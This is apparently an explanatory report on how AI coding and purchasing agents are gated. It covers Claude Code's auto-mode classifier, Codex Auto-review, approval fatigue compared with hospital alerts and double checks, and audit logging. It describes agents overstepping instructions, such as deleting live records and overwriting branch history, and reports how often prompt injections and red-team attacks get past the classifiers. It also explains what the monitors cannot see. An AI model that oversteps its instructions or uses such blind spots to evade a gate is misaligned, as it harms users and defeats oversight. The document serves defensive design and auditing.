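In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews many of the actions that Claude Code would otherwise ask the user to approve. Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview, then made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use the settings for protected health data.

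Most calls go through three steps:

1. The user's own deny, ask and allow rules settle any call that they match.
2. Reading files and editing most files in the project folder go ahead without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and requests to outside systems.

Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every shell command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

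When Claude Code sends the review request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might include an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

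The classifier applies its rules in a fixed order, starting with hard denials, which nothing the user says can override. These include sending private code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Soft denials cover destructive actions that are sometimes legitimate, and either an exception or a specific instruction from the user can clear them. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

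After a block, the agent learns the reason and usually tries another way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If the user approves the next action, auto mode turns back on. If no user was available at that point, the first version shut the agent down. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which is more convenient but makes people less likely to notice an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions.

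Auto mode also addresses part of the problem in Lemkin's project. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee, which would include a code freeze that has to last several days.

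### OpenAI's Codex

Codex relies more heavily on its sandbox. In the usual setting, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder, but has no network access. It must ask for approval to go beyond those limits. The folder that holds the project's version history is read-only, which protects one of the main ways of undoing the agent's work. Codex always asks before using a tool annotated as destructive, even if another annotation marks the same tool as read-only.

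The user normally answers these requests but can hand them to Auto-review, a separate agent that only approves or denies them. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer but doesn't enlarge the sandbox. The reviewer allows low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy permits them. High-risk actions need clear authorisation from the user, and critical ones are never allowed. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

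Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and may still refuse it. This is close to the single-use approval in the UT Austin slides, except that a model makes the final decision.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The sandbox therefore sorted most of the actions with almost no overhead for each. But the reviewer never examined the actions inside the sandbox, where the agent could still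 have damaged the project's own files.

Codex's settings have changed enough this year that older guides can mislead. In August OpenAI retired the "untrusted" policy, which asked the user before running any command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. Teams that relied on it must now write a rule for each type of command they want to check, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that Codex had reached version 0.169.1 by 18 November.

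### Magentic-UI and Dots

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, grades actions by reversibility more directly than either coding agent does. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe it, developers label each type of action in advance:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file: the user must approve.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button: a model decides whether to ask the user.
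- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling: the action goes ahead.

The middle label is sensible because a click might open a menu or place an order. The model also has less power than in auto mode, because it can refer an action to the user but can't forbid one. The weakness is that the fixed labels depend only on the type of action, so even uploading a holiday photograph to a private album always needs approval. Magentic-UI also runs its browser and code in isolated containers, and users can limit which websites it may visit without asking.

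OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that lets Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, make purchases without access to the user's card details. Every purchase requires a security check. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. At its launch in November, the system was available only to Pro subscribers in the US.

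All purchases are therefore in the "ask" tier. That is a cautious starting point, but it treats a $3 notebook like a $3,000 laptop. OpenAI expects to let users delegate more purchasing later, which would make spending limits much more important. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar default for organisations' workspace agents, in which actions that change data need a person's approval unless the agent's author configures them differently.

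| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex with Auto-review | Magentic-UI | Dots purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What goes ahead without review** | Reads, and most edits in the project folder | Whatever the sandbox allows | Actions labelled never irreversible | Nothing |
| **Who decides the rest** | A classifier | A reviewer agent | The user, though a model decides whether to ask about doubtful actions | The user |
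| **What limits the damage** | An optional sandbox | A sandbox, with the network off by default | Containers and a list of permitted websites | A payment token in place of the card details |

### How often the classifiers miss

Anthropic's first classifier worked in two stages. A fast yes-or-no filter leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model reasoned about the action more carefully and could let it through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 harmless actions by its staff's agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

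| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage made auto mode far less annoying but let more dangerous actions through, so an operator with sensitive data might reasonably prefer the fast filter alone. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

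In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. An approval tied to exact arguments would prevent this mistake, because software would compare two digests instead of interpreting a sentence.

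Anthropic later worked with the AI safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks, including data leaks, into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. In a second round of tests, the classifier missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

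The 7% covers both the attacks Apollo had shared and a separate set that Anthropic never had. On the separate set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. If the old classifier had also missed 12% of this set, the new one would miss nearly 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). The improvement therefore seems to apply to new attacks as well as the ones Anthropic had studied.

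These tests are attacks that people designed to find the classifier's weak points. Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The ordinary rate isn't necessarily lower. The first classifier did worse on real oversteps than on artificial data leaks, perhaps because an overeager action can look like help. The announcement doesn't report whether the improved classifier blocks more harmless actions.

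OpenAI's figures for Auto-review are similar. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic oversteps. It missed only 0.7% of prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in something the agent reads) that tried to run outside code, steal passwords or upload data. The miss rate was 9.8% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block. The two companies used different tests, so we can't tell from these numbers whose classifier is better.

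Anthropic also commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so the auto mode result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to injections. The test gives stronger evidence that Auto-review helps, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded against the same OpenAI model with full access. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change these results.

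The number of dangerous actions that get through also depends on how often an agent attempts one. Suppose a company's agents make a million calls a week, and one in 10,000 is dangerous, for a total of 100. A gate that misses 7% of the dangerous calls would let seven through each week, and one that misses 17% would let 17 through. If either gate also blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, it would wrongly stop about 4,000 calls a week.

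### Fixed rules and classifiers compared

**Predictability** is the main advantage of fixed rules, since the same call always gets the same answer. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review trades this certainty for flexibility. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a similar classifier and warns that it "isn't a security boundary", because its decisions are probabilistic.

A classifier's policy can also change with an update. Anthropic's first version blocked agents from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but the current version allows this by default. An operator who wants a person to approve every push should therefore write an explicit rule.

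Fixed rules can surprise people too, usually because several settings interact. Codex has new permission profiles in beta. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, if any configuration file that Codex loads still contains an older sandbox setting, Codex generally uses that setting and ignores the profile. An administrator could write a strict profile and not realise that it has no effect.

Classifiers have better **coverage** than rules. A rule about a command usually matches the command's text, so it can miss the same action in a different form or allow a familiar command with a harmful argument. A classifier can take into account what the command would do, including the contents of a script the agent wrote earlier, but it can only assess the calls that reach it. Claude Code has a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, even those that an allow rule would have approved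 at once, but this delays each command.

Rules and classifiers also differ in **speed and cost**. Checking a rule takes almost no time, while a classifier needs another model call for many actions. Anthropic no longer charges most individual and small-team subscribers for these calls, but on enterprise plans they can count towards usage. Both methods need upkeep. People have to write and update rules, and Huang and Zhou warn that very detailed ones can become a burden. The first version of Anthropic's classifier had more than 20 rules about what to block, and the current documentation lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action.

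Most operators should probably use both fixed controls and a classifier. Fixed rules and withholding credentials are best for actions where a single miss would be unacceptable, such as deleting customer records or sending them outside the company. A classifier is more useful for the many calls that are usually harmless and too varied to list. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this approach in the company's own network policy, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

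Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, even though the paid testers in its study caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

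## Does asking a person to approve risky actions work?

Human approval works poorly when requests are frequent and look routine. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers caught only about one in seven dangerous commands. Hospitals have had similar trouble with drug-safety alerts and with rules requiring two nurses to check a dose. Approval can still be worth having, depending on how much harm the action could do, how likely the reviewer is to notice a mistake, and how much time and effort the review takes.

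### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. In a test environment, they approved or refused an agent's requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's response. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

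| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests repeat. Some of the drop may instead occur because people who approve quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

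Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose, and a developer guarding a live database might check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

The study also leaves out false alarms, so a tester who refused every request would have scored 100% without finishing any work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that it missed far more than the 17% Anthropic had first reported. These objections probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but neither figure reliably predicts results in another workplace.

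### What developers do with real prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By itself, this is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts are for safe commands and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently reading the plans, though they may reject them because they prefer a different approach and not because they see a danger.

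Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action; some cases involved both. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

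Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Hearing about such problems probably doesn't cause careless approvals. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample doesn't represent all developers.

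### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It looked only at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

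Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they can't show by themselves which mode is safer overall. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 500 manual sessions and 2,000 auto mode sessions. About 32 manual sessions (6.3% of 500) and 48 auto mode sessions (2.4% of 2,000) would be harmful, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the real numbers of flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

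### How often clinicians override drug alerts

For decades, prescribing software has interrupted doctors with an alert when they order a drug that may interact with another one the patient takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. The studies vary so much that neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital.

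Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Experts who checked overrides against guidelines and patients' charts judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate. Most overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, but the share for drug interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95%. Doctors usually explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

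Perhaps only a few of the drug interaction alerts at one large teaching hospital needed action. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, all for interactions that the software classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists recommended something different in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, or about one for every 40 overrides reviewed. Nearly half of all the alerts were for a single combination, two types of anticoagulant prescribed together.

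A doctor who sees dozens of pointless warnings for each useful one has good reason to stop reading them, and this is hard to distinguish from fatigue. Ray and Wilson (2026) found that researchers have no clear criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. Drug interaction alerts also have not been proven to improve patients' health, according to *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*.

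### Whether a second nurse catches more errors

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs, often those on the high-alert list, before a patient gets them. In an independent double check, each nurse verifies the drug, dose and patient separately. If the first nurse says "this is 5 mg of morphine, isn't it?", the second is likely to agree.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies and too little evidence that double checks reduce errors. None of the studies measured harm to patients. Three were randomised trials, each with a serious weakness:

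- In an Australian geriatric unit, nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, over 129,234 doses. The researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors.
- In a US trial of insulin injections, double checks seemed to reduce errors, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for which nurse gave each dose.
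- Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. With a double check, 33% caught a wrong dose and 100% caught a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% for single checks. But the double-check group handled insulin and the other group midazolam, and nurses may take more care with insulin anyway.

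Double checks seem less effective in ordinary practice. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, nurses did an independent one for only 1% of doses. For another 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. These checks made no significant difference to errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). Where double checks were optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do one, perhaps because they asked for help when they had a real doubt. The mandatory checks took over 133 hours of nurses' time a day, according to Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine*.

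*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a trial from March 2026, tested double checks that really were independent, with 82 nurses in simulations with planted errors. The nurses caught 77.7% of errors with independent double checks and 66.3% with single checks. Those with at least five years' experience improved from 63.2% to 82.5%. Less experienced nurses did no better in pairs, and caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when checking alone. The researchers attribute this to social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share a task.

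The second nurse caught only about half as many of the remaining errors as one might expect. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors and their misses are unrelated, about 11% will get past both. In the trial, 22% did. Some errors are hard for everyone to catch, so two people tend to miss the same ones, as do two copies of the same AI model.

Johanna Westbrook, who led the observational study, now wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) cites a US children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement and saw no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 patients. But a study of that size could miss rare fatal mistakes, which are the main reason for the rule. ISMP, the institute that publishes the high-alert list, replied to the earlier review in *Published Review of Independent Double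 Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. It accepted that good studies are lacking but defended the judicious use of double checks. Both positions favour fewer checks than many hospitals now require.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × q × H > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, H is the loss that remains after any recovery, and c is the loss from carrying out the review, including the delay. Severity and reversibility both affect H.

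Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong action costs $50,000. Without review, the expected loss is $50 per action. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the wrong actions saves $6.80 of that, and one who catches 89% saves $44.50. The error rate and cost are illustrative, and both catch rates come from one test with clearly dangerous commands.

If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, $6.80 pays for nearly seven minutes. A ten-second look costs 17 cents, so even an inattentive reviewer can be worth having. The danger is that the operator assumes a catch rate near 100% and leaves out other protections. If the shop takes a backup that cuts the loss to $2,000, the same two reviews are worth only 27 cents and $1.78, and the backup doesn't depend on the reviewer's attention.

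The catch rate also depends on how many other prompts the reviewer sees. Suppose a session contains ten of these $50,000 actions and the reviewer catches 17% of mistakes. The ten reviews are worth $85 in total. Now suppose the operator adds 50 prompts for trivial actions ahead of them, and each trivial action has a 1% chance of a $20 mistake. If the catch rate falls to 5% throughout, the ten important reviews are worth $25 and the 50 trivial ones are worth 50 cents in total. The extra prompts have reduced the value of the reviews by about $60, not counting the reviewer's time.

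The formula leaves out the harm of wrongly refusing a good action. That harm is usually small for a coding agent, which can ask again, but it would be decisive for an action like giving naloxone, where a refusal could result in a death.

### Fewer prompts with more information

Asking less often should help, and sandboxes and narrow allow rules for routine work make that possible. If the testers' results carry over, a reviewer who sees only a few prompts might catch 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%. That reviewer would still miss most of them, so the prompts themselves also have to improve.

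Some hospitals have tried separating severe drug-interaction alerts from minor ones. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison of two hospitals with the same interaction checks. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital where the software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% at the hospital where it didn't. The 100% rate suggests that clinicians may have had no way to continue with the order, in which case the severe tier worked as a ban.

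A prompt should also describe an action's effect, since few people can work that out from a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether the user could recover from the action. For Lemkin's database, a useful prompt would have been "This deletes 1,206 executive records from the live database. A backup exists." The gate has to determine those facts independently of the agent.

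In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without scrutiny. The survey can't show that the diffs made them careful, but a diff at least gives a willing reviewer something to check.

Users can also set reusable rules for spending, sending or deleting. These rules replace many hurried decisions with one that the user can think about, although a permission granted in advance may not suit a later situation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests such rules with people who have no professional software background.

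### Approving a whole plan

People probably reject so many plans partly because a plan shows them the purpose of the work as well as the steps. Reviewing plans also suits the kinds of mistakes that people notice. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

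A good plan for the company that wants to remove duplicate customer records might be to save the affected rows, merge 212 pairs, and send 198 letters with the attached text. A manager can read that in a minute and might notice that 212 is far too many. Approving each merge separately would require 212 decisions, and nobody would see the total.

Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. The gate still has to compare each action with the approved list and stop any that isn't on it, such as a 213th merge when the person approved 212. Plans can also grow too large to review, much as surgeons wrote larger first prescriptions once hydrocodone refills became harder to get. An operator could limit how many records or how much money one plan can involve, and require separate approval for any irreversible step.

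### Machine review before human review

A classifier is a better first reviewer than a person because it can check every action without getting tired. But as Willison pointed out, the classifier in Anthropic's test still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands it missed, so the classifier and testers together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. With the same illustrative figures as before, having a person read everything the classifier allows would be worth about 28 cents per action.

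Another risk is that people will approve the blocked actions sent to them. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If they had been able to overrule it and had made the same choices, the combined system would have caught only 137 of the 1,053, slightly fewer than the testers caught alone. People would probably look harder at a rare warning with a stated reason than at a routine prompt, but the hospital alerts suggest that this extra attention fades if the warnings are often wrong.

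The person's role should therefore depend on the tier. For moderately harmful actions, a user can reasonably overrule the classifier, because the classifier makes mistakes too. For the most harmful actions, a block should stand until someone other than the hurried user has reviewed it. The pharmacists at the teaching hospital had a similar role. They had relevant expertise and came to the decision separately from the doctor who had overridden the alert.

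### A second person for the top tier

The nursing evidence supports a second approver only for a small number of very harmful actions. The 2026 trial's double checks took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs, which would cost $5 at $60 an hour. If a second reviewer raises the catch rate from 66.3% to 77.7%, as in that trial, and the chance of a mistake is one in 1,000, the second review is worth $5.70 for an action that could lose $50,000, barely more than it costs. For an action that could lose $5 million, such as deleting a company's only copy of its customer data, it is worth $570.

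Those figures assume an independent check, which the children's hospital almost never achieved. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because they were interrupted or short of time, no colleague was free, or they believed the risk was low. They recommend requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

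Software can enforce some of this more easily than a hospital ward can. A gate can send the request to two people at once, hide each person's answer from the other, and refuse the action unless both approve. It can also require the second reviewer to type the amount or the database name instead of clicking a button. The operator still has to choose reviewers who understand the action, because in the trial a second check helped only when the nurses were experienced.

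## Who should set the tiers, and how can compliance be audited?

The organisation that deploys an agent is usually best placed to set its tiers, because it knows what data the agent can reach and whether the backups work. But it has a reason to set them too low, because it bears the burden of every approval while its customers often bear the harm from a mistake. Outsiders can correct for this only if they can check what the agent did, who allowed it and under which rule. They need a log for this, which the gate should write rather than the agent.

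### What a log entry should contain

The shop's $620 refund for order 8841 went to a manager because it was over the $500 limit. A useful log entry for it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the refund | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Number and times** | Entry 51,208; requested 14:32, completed 14:42 | Whether entries are missing |
| **Agent** | Refund agent 3, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools | Whether errors began after an update |
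| **Principal** | Customer service department | For whom the agent was acting |
| **Exact call** | Refund; order 8841; $620.00; original card | What the agent asked for |
| **Facts checked** | Customer paid $655; no earlier refund | Whether the gate had the right information |
| **Tier and rule** | Ask; refund rule, version 7 | Whether the gate applied the right rule |
| **Approver** | Manager 12, who had the request open for 35 seconds | Whether the approver had the authority, and time to read |
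| **Override and reason** | None | Who set a rule aside, and why |
| **Saved state** | Location and digest of the earlier order record | Whether someone could restore it |
| **Outcome** | Completed; payment service's reference number | Whether the payment service has the same record |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, recommends giving each agent a unique identity that software can verify. The identity should be tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and the record should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. If five agents share one employee's account, nobody can tell from the log which of them made a refund.

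The reason for an override should be specific enough to check, such as "Customer's flight leaves in an hour" rather than "urgent". The agent's own explanation can go in a separate field. It may help identify the cause of an error, but it isn't proof of what happened.

A log with exact arguments may contain passwords or patients' messages. The gate can leave out passwords, store sensitive text separately under tighter access, and keep only a digest of that text in the log. If the law later requires the operator to delete the text, the log entry can stay as it is.

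### How chained digests reveal tampering

A digest changes if anyone alters the text behind it. To protect a whole log, the gate calculates each entry's digest from the entry and the digest before it:

digest *n* = H(entry *n*, digest *n* − 1)

H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. If someone changes the amount in entry 51,208 from $620 to $260, the entry no longer matches its digest. Correcting that digest would break the match at entry 51,209, and so on to the end of the log. Removing or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain.

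Anyone who controls the entire log can still change an entry and recalculate every later digest. The gate should therefore frequently send the latest digest somewhere neither the agent nor its operators can overwrite it, such as the auditor's account. If it does this hourly, a rewritten log won't match the auditor's copy, although someone could still alter or remove entries from the last hour. Sending the entries too is better, because the auditor can't recover the originals from a digest.

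The chain protects an entry only after the gate has written it. If a compromised gate sends $620 and records $260, the false entry will pass every check. The log also leaves out any action that bypassed the gate. An auditor can look for both problems by comparing the log with records that somebody else keeps. If the payment service lists 412 refunds for November and the gate's log has 410, two are unaccounted for.

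Even an accurate and complete log can't prove that the manager read the request in those 35 seconds, or that the refund was a good decision.

### Sampling by tier

If the shop's agent takes 100,000 actions in a month and the gate blocks another 60 attempts, a random sample of all these would consist almost entirely of order lookups. The auditor should therefore sample each tier separately.

| Tier | Actions in the month | What the auditor reviews |
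|---|---|---|
| **Go ahead** | 95,000 | 300 at random |
| **Go ahead and notify** | 4,000 | 300 at random, plus any that someone cancelled |
| **Ask** | 1,000, including 20 deletions of customer records | 300 at random, plus all 20 deletions and every override |
| **Stop** | 60 refused attempts | All 60 |

If the auditor finds no errors in the 300 "go ahead" actions, the true error rate could still be about 1%. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 random actions is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so 0.99% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of cases, as for Doctronic's renewals, gives 1%.

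A rate of 1% would mean 950 errors a month in this tier. That may be tolerable if the usual error is looking up the wrong order. The bound also assumes the auditor notices every error. An auditor who notices only half of them can't rule out a rate of about 2%. The 300 actions must come from across the month, since 300 from one afternoon may all be the same easy task.

Sampling is much less useful for a rare, severe action. A random sample of 300 from the month's 100,000 actions would have only about a 6% chance of including any of the 20 deletions. Reviewing all 20 shows whether those deletions were right, but even if they all were, the upper bound on the error rate for future deletions would be 14%. Even a 1% error rate would mean a wrongful deletion about every five months.

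The auditor would need about 30,000 deletions without an error to bring the bound down to one in 10,000, which would take 125 years at 20 a month. The shop therefore can't use a clean audit to justify letting the agent delete customer records on its own. Running thousands of trial deletions on a copy of the data would help if the trials resemble real cases, but the shop should still keep a backup that the agent can't reach.

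### Replaying the log against the rules

Software can check all of the gate's decisions because automated checks take fewer resources than human review. It runs each logged call through the version of the rules in force at the time and compares the result with the recorded tier. The calls must run in their original order, because cumulative limits depend on earlier calls. A mismatch may point to a fault in the gate, a missing log entry or a rule that someone changed without giving it a new version number.

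The auditor can also replay the log against a proposed rule to estimate how many more approvals the rule would require. But the auditor can't tell from a replay whether the rule is sensible, or what the agent would have done if an approval request had been answered differently.

The written rules may also differ from what the agent can actually do. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credential allows it to write. An auditor should also inspect the credentials and try some forbidden actions in a test environment.

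### Restore drills

Many actions are in the "go ahead" tier because someone is supposed to be able to undo them. A restore drill tests whether they can. The auditor picks past actions at random from the log and sets up a copy of the live system. The person who would normally handle the recovery then tries to reverse those actions in the copy, using only their usual permissions. The auditor records whether the earlier state came back in full, whether other people's later changes survived, and how long the recovery took, since restoring a payroll file in six hours is little help if employees are due to be paid in two.

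The sample should include old actions, because some services, like Replit, keep only a few days' history by default. If 30 drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. If a drill fails, every action that relies on the same recovery route should move to the "ask" tier until someone fixes it. The auditor also has to check access and delivery records to see whether an outsider saw the change before the reversal, because a drill can't show that.

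### Overrides, near misses and planted errors

A near miss is a wrong action that was stopped before it did harm. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give earlier warning. But a falling count could mean either that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped reporting. The gate's own count of refused actions doesn't depend on staff reports.

IMDA recommends tracking how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond to its requests. The law firm DLA Piper recommends looking for patterns in overrides and using them to update the rules. For example, if the shop's staff use the emergency override every Friday evening, the shop may have no approver on duty then.

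Hsu and colleagues propose a more direct test of approvers. The operator occasionally puts a harmless but incorrect request in the queue, makes sure it can't run, and records whether the reviewer catches it. An auditor can also check how long reviewers take to approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. If reviewers are approving by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the deployment as acting without approval, whatever its settings are.

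A company can run all of these checks itself, but outsiders then have less reason to trust the results. Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. At the first, the company compiles a description from its own documents and settings. At the second, it tests the agent, and at the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. The first level takes little enough effort to cover every agent. The third is worth the effort for an agent that can move money or delete records, and a regulator could reasonably have required it of Doctronic, whose own doctors reviewed its renewals.

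### Five candidates for setting the tiers

| Who | Main advantage | Conflict of interest | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deploying organisation** | Knows its data, backups and customers | Saves money when it skips approvals | Minutes |
| **Tool maker** | Knows what each command does | Fewer prompts make a tool more pleasant to use | Each new release |
| **Shared registry** | One careful test can serve many users | Depends on who pays for it | Days to months |
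| **Standards body** | Gives everyone the same terms and tests | Members may favour rules that suit their products | Usually years |
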